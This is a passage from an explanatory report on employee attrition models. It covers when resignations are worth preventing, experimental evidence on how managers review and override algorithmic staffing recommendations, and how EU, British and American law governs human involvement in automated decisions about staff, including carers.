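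Some resignations are also not worth preventing. The grocery chain's executives wanted to halve turnover among cashiers rather than eliminate it, because they thought some turnover helped them adjust staffing to demand. At the American technology company, Hoffman and Tadelis found that better managers reduced regretted resignations by a larger percentage than resignations the company did not regret. Among new recruits and people who had changed manager, non-regretted resignations may even have risen slightly under better managers, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

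"Regretted" describes only the employer's view. More than half of the cashiers who quit the grocery chain were unemployed three months later, so many of them might have been better off staying, whether or not the company missed them. Others are right to leave, such as an employee who wants to join a partner who has found work abroad, or a nurse who has a better job offer and no future in her current post. A manager who presses them to stay, or makes them feel guilty about leaving their colleagues, may get a few more months of work from someone who would rather be elsewhere.

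The manager can still make such a departure easier, for example by agreeing on a last day that suits the family, reducing the person's workload during the notice period, writing a fair reference and saying clearly that the person would be welcome back. This will not improve that year's turnover figures, but it may help the employer later if the person returns or recommends it to others. The colleagues who stay will also see how their manager treats someone in difficulty.

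The office manager might decide that she wants to spend her father's last year with him, and different hours would not change her mind. But three weeks after a stroke, few people know how long the care will last or whether they can bear to do it full time. If her manager could arrange a few months of unpaid leave, she could decide later, when she knew more, and could still resign when the leave ended.

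## What happens when people review algorithmic decisions about staff

An employer with both a model and well-informed managers would ideally rely on each where it is stronger. In the earlier example, that meant following the manager on the ten employees she knew something decisive about and the model on the other 990. Many experiments have tested whether people can be this selective about following a machine's recommendations. Most of the experiments about staff concern hiring.

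### Advice, approval and appeals

Employers use "human oversight" for quite different jobs. Suppose a hospital has software that picks which nurses should get a retention bonus. If the software gives advice, the ward manager sees every nurse's score and chooses the names herself. If her job is approval, she gets a finished list, and each nurse on it gets the bonus unless the manager crosses out that nurse's name. If she handles appeals, payroll pays the bonuses without asking her, and she looks at a case only when a nurse complains about not getting one.

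A manager who approves a list can remove people the model flagged wrongly, but she can't add people it missed. In the invented workforce of 1,000, the model flags 240 people, of whom 60 will leave, and misses another 40 leavers. She may spare some of the 180 stayers a pointless conversation, but recall can't rise above 60%, and it falls if she crosses out someone who will leave. If she could see everyone's score, she might notice that someone with a low score was in trouble.

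An appeal brings in information from the employee, who usually has the most. But employees can only appeal against a decision they know about, and Hewlett-Packard's staff didn't know the company was scoring them. The office manager wouldn't have appealed against her score of 6% even if she had seen it, because it was probably about right on 1 March.

Some errors are visible only to someone who looks at the whole system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from hiring in which a manager judges whether the AI is suitable for each applicant, a technician monitors its overall performance and a compliance officer looks into possible unfairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls someone who approves each decision "in the loop" and people who set objectives and review overall results "over the loop". An attrition model needs both kinds of oversight, because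 a manager with eight staff could not tell whether it flags carers twice as often as their colleagues.

### When overrides help

An override is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Suppose managers review the model's 1,000 predictions, of which 780 are correct, and override 25 of them. Ten overrides fix an error and 15 create one.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 780 | 220 |
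| Ten overrides that fix an error | +10 | −10 |
| Fifteen overrides that create an error | −15 | +15 |
| Model with overrides | 775 | 225 |

For yes-or-no predictions, the general rule is:

change in correct predictions = number of overrides × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

Here 40% of the 25 overrides are right, so the change is 25 × (0.8 − 1), or −5. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. The managers could truthfully cite ten cases in which they corrected the model, even though the employer would have been better off without the overrides.

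Some errors also matter more than others. If the ten fixes are leavers the model had missed, and the 15 new errors are stayers who get an unnecessary half-hour conversation, the overrides are probably worthwhile, because replacing one nurse can cost £12,000. If the 15 are leavers whom managers took off the list, counting errors understates the damage.

To be right more than half the time, a reviewer has to recognise the model's mistakes, which usually takes information the model doesn't have. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the decision and enough time to think about it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, argues that having a human reviewer is weak evidence of a sound process unless the reviewer has all three. At Hewlett-Packard, the few senior managers who saw the scores had ample authority but can't have known most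 of the 330,000 employees. Time is a problem even in a small company, because reviewing 240 flags at 15 minutes each takes 60 hours.

Two earlier works made researchers more doubtful about oversight in general. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight they require, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone had beaten the AI, and worse where the AI alone had beaten people.

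### Managers who overrode a hiring test

The best evidence on overrides by real managers comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for job applicants. The companies were hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work, and the median recruit stayed 99 days. The test covered skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated 48% of applicants green (the best rating), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

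After a location adopted the test, new recruits stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant instead of a green one, or a red applicant instead of a yellow or green one. The data covered 445 managers and 91,000 people hired after the test came in. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions that were possible with their applicants.

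Managers who made more exceptions ended up with recruits who left sooner. If managers made exceptions mainly because they knew something useful, those recruits should have stayed longer. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) went with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter, or about a week for someone who would otherwise have stayed 99 days. The gap remained when the researchers compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

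The study was observational, and managers who ignore a test may be worse at hiring in other ways. The researchers also had no record of job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely to have happened.

Hoffman and colleagues also made a more direct check. They compared applicants whom a manager had passed over, but who got a job at the same location in a later month, with the people hired ahead of them. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired first, but only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired first, a gap that could have been chance. The case against overrides is therefore strongest where managers hired applicants with the worst rating.

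At the six companies with data on output per hour, people hired by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive. This suggests that managers were not accepting shorter stays in return for better workers.

Even so, the result is an average, and some of the exceptions were probably good ones. These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. They relied on a CV and an interview, and had little chance to find out later that they had been wrong. Hoffman and colleagues accept that a manager's own information may be more useful in complex jobs, or where the manager works with the person regularly.

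### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers are prone to both algorithm aversion and automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and it may be why a manager keeps hiring people with red ratings. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

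In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far people follow a racially biased AI. They recruited 528 people in the United States through an online research platform. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were matched for quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations from what they thought was an AI. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

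| AI's recommendations | Chance that the AI favoured white candidates | Chance that people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The moderate bias towards white candidates was based on that of real language models, and participants reproduced it almost exactly. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still moved a long way towards them when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for these jobs.

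The four qualified candidates in the experiment were equally good, so participants could use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a weaker candidate. An employer that breaks thousands of ties in the same direction will still discriminate on a large scale. But participants had little evidence against the AI's choices, so the result mainly shows what reviewers do when they have little other information. A manager with 40 staff who hardly knows some of them is in much the same position.

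Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, even though the AI never recommended that person. Wilson and colleagues removed those rounds from the analysis, so the close match with the AI comes from rounds in which people had read the CVs with at least some care.

Automation bias is clearer among doctors because they have their own evidence to judge from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

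More accurate software can make reviewers less careful. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a summary of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to the summary, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. This is understandable, because people who rarely find a mistake, such as one in every 50 cases, will soon stop looking hard.

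The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result with professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

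About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, but they still followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair AI's.

Neither group followed the advice very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation. That comparison probably overstates how well the AI performed, because the researchers had trained it on results from the same group of applicants, but the professionals clearly left some useful advice unused.

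The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and professionals favoured men with the discriminatory one. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality, and the professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. Human review therefore failed to block the discriminatory AI, and it brought some of the reviewers' own bias back into the fair AI's decisions.

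The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. The American participants chose between equally good candidates, so they had little reason to resist the AI. The European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview scores, and the researchers had just asked them which kinds of applicant they preferred. People seem to give the AI less weight when they already have opinions, whether or not those opinions are sound.

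### Why managers waste what they know

Having private information doesn't mean that a reviewer will use it well. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested a habit they call naïve advice weighting. People make their own estimate, look at the algorithm's, and settle on something in between:

final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

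People give their own judgement about the same weight, w, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Suppose the office manager's boss always averages her own estimate with the algorithm's, so w is 0.5. On 4 March she considers two people. She knows about the stroke, but she has only a hunch about the other employee.

| | Model's score | Boss's own estimate | Halfway | A better answer |
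|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | 6% | 60% | 33% | Close to 60% |
| Colleague she has a hunch about | 10% | 40% | 25% | Close to 10% |

She would do better to follow her own judgement on the ten people she knows about and the model's on the 990 she doesn't. Instead, she stays too close to the model when judging the ten and departs from it too much on the rest.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's forecasts to refer to. They tended to average the forecasts with their own predictions, and Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate that this increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, which cut the error by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the forecast only for facts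 the algorithm didn't have, and the error fell by 34%.

Participants were predicting sales, so the percentages won't apply to resignations. The second result is still encouraging for employers, because a list of inputs is easy to provide. A manager who reads that a score uses salary, length of service and absence up to 1 March can work out that it doesn't include a phone call on 3 March.

Reviewers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the model raises an employee's score to 20% because she has been absent a lot. Her odds of leaving have gone from 0.11 to 0.25, so the absences have multiplied them by 2.25. If her manager has also noticed the absences, treats them as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 2.25 again, he gets 0.56, or a 36% chance, although he has added no new information.

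Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave an AI's reading too little weight compared with their own and didn't allow for the overlap between the two (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). Amin, Bennouna and colleagues model the same problem mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where a person with private information may combine it badly with a recommendation. They use the term "correlation neglect" for counting the shared information twice. Managers who review attrition scores are likely to be prone to it, because they notice absence and falling performance, which the models also use.

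### From job applicants to existing staff

None of these experiments gave managers attrition scores for their own staff. In the hiring-test study, managers barely knew the people they were judging, so the result probably applies more to an HR officer at head office who reviews a list of 240 names than to a line manager.

A line manager's favouritism and grudges can distort her reviews of the model's predictions as well as her own predictions. If the model flags a nurse as likely to leave and the nurse can't stand her supervisor, the supervisor may well reject the flag and write that the nurse is happy, so someone else needs to review the case.

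Attrition scores are also easier to ignore than hiring recommendations. A recruiter has to hire somebody, so there is a record of whether she followed the recommendation. A manager who does nothing about a risk score has in effect rejected it, but nobody can tell whether she disagreed with it, forgot about it or never opened the report. Managers may also return to their old habits over time, which an experiment that lasts 25 minutes can't detect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.

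A low score might also make managers less alert. If the monthly report lists three people in a team of eight, the manager may assume the other five are fine and put off talking to them. This would be automation bias even though the report makes no recommendation about those five. It could be the most damaging kind for people like the office manager, whose troubles begin after the model has run.

Outcomes are easier to observe when predicting departures than when hiring, because a company finds out whether each employee left but never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. However, a manager's response to a flag can change whether the employee leaves, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether she was right to accept or reject the flag.

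Managers reviewing attrition predictions will probably split the difference too, because this tendency concerns how people combine two numbers and doesn't depend on the job. It is much less certain how often their overrides would be right. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that empirical research on oversight consists largely of controlled studies of artificial tasks, and describes a disconnect between research and practice.

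Researchers could narrow that gap with an experiment in an ordinary company. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a randomised hiring study in which an AI carried out the interviews, recruiters made the decisions, and the researchers tracked job offers, retention and productivity. It also recommends comparing people who work alone with people who see a prediction, with or without an explanation. For attrition, an employer could randomly assign some managers to see no scores, some to see scores alone, and others to see scores with a list of relevant information the model lacks. The employer would then compare how many people left each group's teams, which matters more than whether the managers agreed with the model.

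### Ways to improve the review

General warnings don't seem to help much. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) found that people given an AI's ranking of applicants tended to stick with it, and those who searched for more information chose better. Reminding participants that they were responsible for the decision, or explaining the AI's possible shortcomings, did not change the link between how widely they searched and how well they chose. The warning about discrimination in the European experiment didn't work either.

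Employers also cannot assume that managers will read the explanation of a score. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants acting as loan officers often chose not to find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. The list of what a score includes and leaves out should therefore appear next to the score, where managers can see it without clicking.

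A more specific remedy is to have managers write down their own estimate before they see the model's. This protects their estimate from anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to move towards the first number they see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a risk score and their decisions became no more accurate. Recording the estimates first also lets the employer compare managers fairly with the model.

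But a manager who has written down 40% and then sees a score of 10% can simply split the difference. The employer could keep her first estimate for comparison and base the decision on how far she thinks the score should move because of something the model doesn't know. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* calls this a private information adjustment. It proves that, when people make random errors, asking them for this adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking them for a complete forecast. To make a complete forecast, the manager has to weigh salary, service and absence again, which she will do less consistently than the model. The adjustment might be plus 54 points for the office manager, and it should be zero for the colleague with nothing behind the hunch.

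Employers can also ask managers to give a written reason for each override. Another person can check a reason such as "turned down a job nearer home last week", while "I just don't see it" shows that the manager had nothing to add. But overriding then takes longer than agreeing, which encourages busy managers to agree. Asking for one sentence whether managers agree or override would remove that incentive, but it would add paperwork. There is little direct evidence on whether written reasons improve decisions about staff.

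Auditing overrides has better support. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing them to detect bias and improve the system. The professionals they interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on how their decisions turned out. The hiring-test study shows that a company can do this audit with records it already has, but that study had about 200 hires per manager. A manager with a team of eight will typically see less than one resignation a year, so an employer would have to combine many managers' overrides to learn anything.

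The audit also has to check whether the people managers cross out are less likely to leave than other flagged people, and whether the people they add are more likely to leave than others the model didn't flag. Counting how many of the crossed-out employees stay is not enough, because 75% of flagged employees in the invented workforce stay anyway. A manager who crossed out every name without reading the list would be right three times out of four and would miss every leaver on it.

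| Managers' overrides | People | Leavers if managers chose at random | Leavers if managers know something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed off the list | 80 | 20 (25%) | 8 (10%) |
| Added to the list | 20 | 1 (5%) | 6 (30%) |

The figures in the last column are invented, but differences that large would be hard to explain by chance. The employer would again have to account for any help that managers gave the 20 people they added.

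The strictest remedy is to accept an override only for a reason on a list drawn up in advance, such as a job offer, a partner's move or a new caring duty. This would rule out hunches and some favouritism, but also any true broken leg, because that is an event nobody thought to list. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies might restrict managers' discretion, especially for those who make many exceptions, but warn that this could demoralise managers and waste what the well-informed ones know.

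A rule about the type of fact would work better than a closed list. The employer could accept any specific fact that is not among the model's inputs or that arose after its last update. The stroke would meet both conditions. An impression such as "She seems less keen than she used to be" would not qualify, but managers could record such impressions as ratings for the model to use as inputs.

Some economists would divide cases between people and AI instead of having them decide together. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's confident predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and pass uncertain cases to people. Also showing those people the AI's prediction added almost no benefit. The research on radiologists reached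 a similar conclusion.

That policy would have failed the office manager. A score of 6% looks like a confident prediction that she will stay, so the system would have decided her case without human input. A model's confidence depends on the data it has, and nothing in her data had changed. For attrition, the employer would have to divide cases by whether the manager knows something that is missing from the data, and it can find that out only by asking the manager.

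## What the law requires of human involvement

Suppose a clinic administrator looks after her mother, who has dementia. In the past year she has taken nine days of special leave and two weeks of sick leave for stress. An attrition model gives her a risk score of 40%. Her manager has one promotion to offer, sees the score and promotes a colleague with a score of 8%. Nobody tells the administrator that the score exists.

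Whether she has a legal complaint depends partly on where the clinic is. In the European Union it also depends on how heavily the manager relied on the score and what data went into it.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the oldest of the relevant rules. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lost promotion probably counts as a similarly significant effect, because it changes a person's pay and career. The word "solely" has long been a concern, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. A manager who glances at a score before turning someone down can say that he made the decision himself.

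The leading case is CJEU (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The court worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain a score that someone else had calculated.

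An attrition score from an outside supplier fits this pattern fairly well, since it also predicts behaviour and the clinic may not know how the supplier weights the inputs. The pattern is harder to apply to a clinic that builds its own model, because the clinic calculates the score and makes the decision, so it can explain both.

Either way, someone would have to show that managers draw strongly on the score. Suppose that over two years 50 people with high scores and 200 with low scores apply for promotion, and managers promote 60 of the 200 (30%). If they promote only one of the 50, the score looks close to decisive, unless the two groups differ in something like experience. If they promote 12 of the 50 (24%), it looks like a minor factor at most. The refusal rate for people with high scores isn't enough evidence on its own, because it is 76% even in the second case. The administrator knows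 only her own result, so a regulator or a court would have to obtain the figures from the clinic.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that human involvement made no difference, because the banks followed the scores in almost all cases. That is a fair reading of the result, but the court did not say how much thought a human reviewer must give each case.

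The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that more directly in April 2023, in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown the reviews were much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The court also ordered Ola to tell drivers more about its automated assessments of them. Under the Uber ruling, a manager's signature alone is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. But the administrator's manager knows both candidates and may have compared their work, which would be hard to call symbolic.

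If Article 22 applies, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A clinic would struggle to show that it needs a resignation forecast to carry out an employment contract. Consent is doubtful too, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer. Even under the contract or consent exception, the administrator could insist that a person review her case, and she could give her side and contest the result. She could also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

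### Sickness records, family illness and emotions

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include health data. The administrator's sick leave for stress is health data, and so is any record of her mother's dementia, even though the mother isn't the employee. An employer needs a specific legal ground to use such data, and a ground for calculating sick pay doesn't automatically cover predicting who will resign.

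Decisions that fall under Article 22 face a stricter rule and can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A clinic that fed sickness records into a model and decided promotions by the score alone would almost certainly break the law. If a manager really makes the decision, the stricter rule does not apply, but the clinic still needs a legal ground for using the records.

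Information about caring responsibilities is not special category data in itself, and nine days coded only as "special leave" may reveal nothing about anyone's health. However, removing the obviously sensitive columns doesn't always solve the problem, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. In that case, a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation.

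The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is in the Act's chapter on prohibited practices, most of which has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. It covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it would cover the ceiling cameras at the Chinese technology company described earlier. It doesn't cover software that infers a low mood from the wording of an email, or a model that treats stress-related absence as a sign of leaving. Employees have to rely on the GDPR in those cases.

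### Is an attrition score "high-risk"?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists most of the uses that qualify, including employment. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* says this category covers recruitment, decisions about the terms of work, promotion and termination, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and evaluating workers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines include tools that support promotion decisions in this category.

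A system can't escape the high-risk category just because managers are free to ignore its score. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes a tool that ranks job candidates as high-risk even though recruiters can review and override its rankings. It gives the same classification to a law firm's system that scores billing hours, email responsiveness and other behaviour to decide how to share out clients. The high-risk category is much broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which largely depends on how much the person relied on the system.

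None of the Commission's examples is an attrition score, so its status depends on what the system is for. A system sold to help decide whom to promote is clearly covered. The case is harder if the supplier sells it only to prompt conversations about staying, because the Act's first test is the supplier's intended purpose. An employer that uses such a tool for a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's heavier duties, but it isn't clear that this happens when one manager privately lets a score influence a promotion.

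Suppliers can avoid the high-risk class if their system does only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission exempts software that compiles attendance records into monthly reports, because it doesn't score or flag anyone. It also exempts a writing assistant that tidies up promotion reports after managers have finished their evaluations. A system that scores each employee's risk of leaving could not use this exemption. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* explains that, under the draft guidelines, a system on the high-risk list loses the exemption if it profiles people, and that profiling includes automatically evaluating a person's reliability or behaviour.

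### What employers must do, and from when

Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. The table applies the main ones to the administrator, assuming that the clinic's system is high-risk.

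| The employer must | What this would mean for the administrator |
|---|---|
| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system | She would know that the clinic scores its staff |
| Tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them | She would know that a score played a part in promotions |
| Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Someone able to question the score would be responsible for it |
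| Use relevant and representative input data, where it controls the data | The clinic would have to consider whether old leave records belong in the model |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Evidence of her score might survive long enough for a complaint |

A public hospital would also have to check that the supplier had registered the system in an EU database, and could not use an unregistered system.

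An administrator who believes she lost a promotion because of her mother's illness might also have a right to an explanation. The Austrian regulator's summary, RTR's *Deployer obligations*, says people can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. She could reasonably say her case meets this condition, since equal treatment is a fundamental right.

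These duties would give her a good deal of information, but they would not stop the manager from choosing her colleague. Article 26 does not limit how much weight a score may carry in a promotion.

She can't rely on any of them yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the delay did not roll back any rules already in force, so the ban on inferring emotions still applies.

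The Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, which lasts until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified who benefits. Analysts regularly retrain attrition models on new leavers, so how long the grace period lasts for these models depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Routine retraining with the same inputs may not count.

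The amendment also weakened employers' duty to train staff who use AI. They must now take measures to support those employees' understanding of it, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The amendment also lets employers use special-category data to look for bias in high-risk systems, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A clinic could therefore test whether its model flags disabled employees more often than others. The same test would be harder for carers, because most have never officially told their employer that they are carers.

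### Stronger rights for people who work through apps

Suppose the carer is a courier for a food-delivery app whose software predicts that he will soon quit, and the company then leaves him out of a better-paid tier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers systems that "take or support" significant decisions, including those about "promotion or its equivalent". He therefore wouldn't have to prove that the software decided alone.

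The company would have to tell him which data and main parameters the system uses and how important each is. He could get an explanation, talk to a contact person with the authority to deal with his case, and ask for a review. The company would have two weeks to answer in writing. If the decision had infringed his rights, the company would have to correct it or, if that was impossible, compensate him.

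The directive also requires that reviewers have the authority to override the software, and it bars the company from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise mistreating them for using it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the authority but doesn't include that protection. Every two years, the company must evaluate how decisions made or supported by software affect workers, and it must involve the workers' representatives. A person must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account, or any other decision that would harm the worker as much. Being denied a better-paid tier is probably less harmful, so the directive might let software decide it, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

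The limits on data go further than the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions. Platforms may not use these systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or to infer a worker's health. They also may not collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work. A platform could not lawfully use an app to infer from a courier's cancelled shifts that he is depressed, but it could still treat the cancellations as a sign that he will leave, which might harm him as much. The ban also stops the platform from using software to identify workers in distress so that it can help them.

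Few couriers have these rights in practice. A directive generally binds private companies only after a country has written it into national law, and the deadline for that was 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), which draws on a count by EUobserver. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted three, without Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

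About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. On the day of the deadline for governments to adopt new rules on this work, a Commission vice-president urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Unions also worry that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026).

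The directive doesn't cover the administrator, even in Italy, because her clinic isn't a platform. Two people with the same caring duties and the same risk score can therefore have very different rights.

### Discrimination against carers

Her best claim may have little to do with AI. EU law forbids discrimination at work because of disability, and the disability need not be the employee's own. In 2008, in *Coleman v Attridge Law*, the Court of Justice held that an employer may not treat an employee worse because her child is disabled. In September 2025, in *Bervidi*, it extended the principle to indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage. It also held that employers may have to adapt working conditions for an employee who cares for a disabled child.

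Both cases concerned parents of disabled children, but the reasoning could well extend to a daughter whose mother has dementia. If the manager passed her over because of her mother's illness, that would be direct discrimination. More likely, he knew only her score. She could then argue that relying on it disadvantages people who care for disabled relatives, because the leave they take raises their scores. Since women do more of the caring, she might also have a claim for indirect sex discrimination.

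The clinic could defend an indirect effect by showing that it had a legitimate aim, such as promoting people who will stay, and used proportionate means. The model's accuracy would then be evidence of whether the means were proportionate. In the invented workforce of 1,000, three out of four flagged employees were going to stay anyway, so refusing to promote flagged staff would mostly hurt people who had no plans to leave. A court might well find that disproportionate.

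She would still need evidence that the model scores carers higher. One person's score can't show that, and the clinic may have no list of carers to check against.

### Britain and the United States

British and American rules on automated decisions were changing quickly in 2025 and 2026. This outline describes them as of early 2026, and parts may be out of date, so readers should check the official texts before relying on it.

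In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a looser rule. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Employers may make such decisions about staff if they tell the person, let them comment, and offer human review and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use health data or another special category of data, so the administrator's sick leave could matter a good deal if the clinic were in Britain and the manager had simply followed the score. The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has long held that a reviewer must weigh up the result rather than just apply it.

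Britain's Equality Act 2010 has no category for carers either, but it does cover direct discrimination because of another person's disability.

The United States has no general federal right to human review of decisions about staff. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers from denying someone a job or benefit because of the known disability of a person they associate with. The requirement that the disability be known is an obstacle for the administrator, because her manager may have seen only her score. The Act also doesn't require her employer to adjust her hours so she can care for her mother. But if she had taken leave under the federal family-leave law, her employer could not count it against her when deciding on a promotion. If a model raised her score because of that leave, the employer could break this rule without anyone noticing.

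California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for employers that use automated technology for significant decisions, including promotions. From 1 January 2027, these employers must notify people, give them access to information and, in some cases, let them opt out. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Separate civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated systems.

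California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, in October 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, so its main ban would not have covered the administrator's promotion. Supporters introduced a new version in 2026. Colorado passed a wide-ranging law on AI discrimination in 2024 but postponed its start to 30 June 2026, while legislators continued to debate narrowing it. Employers in either state need to check for later changes.

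### Three ways the duties can miss her

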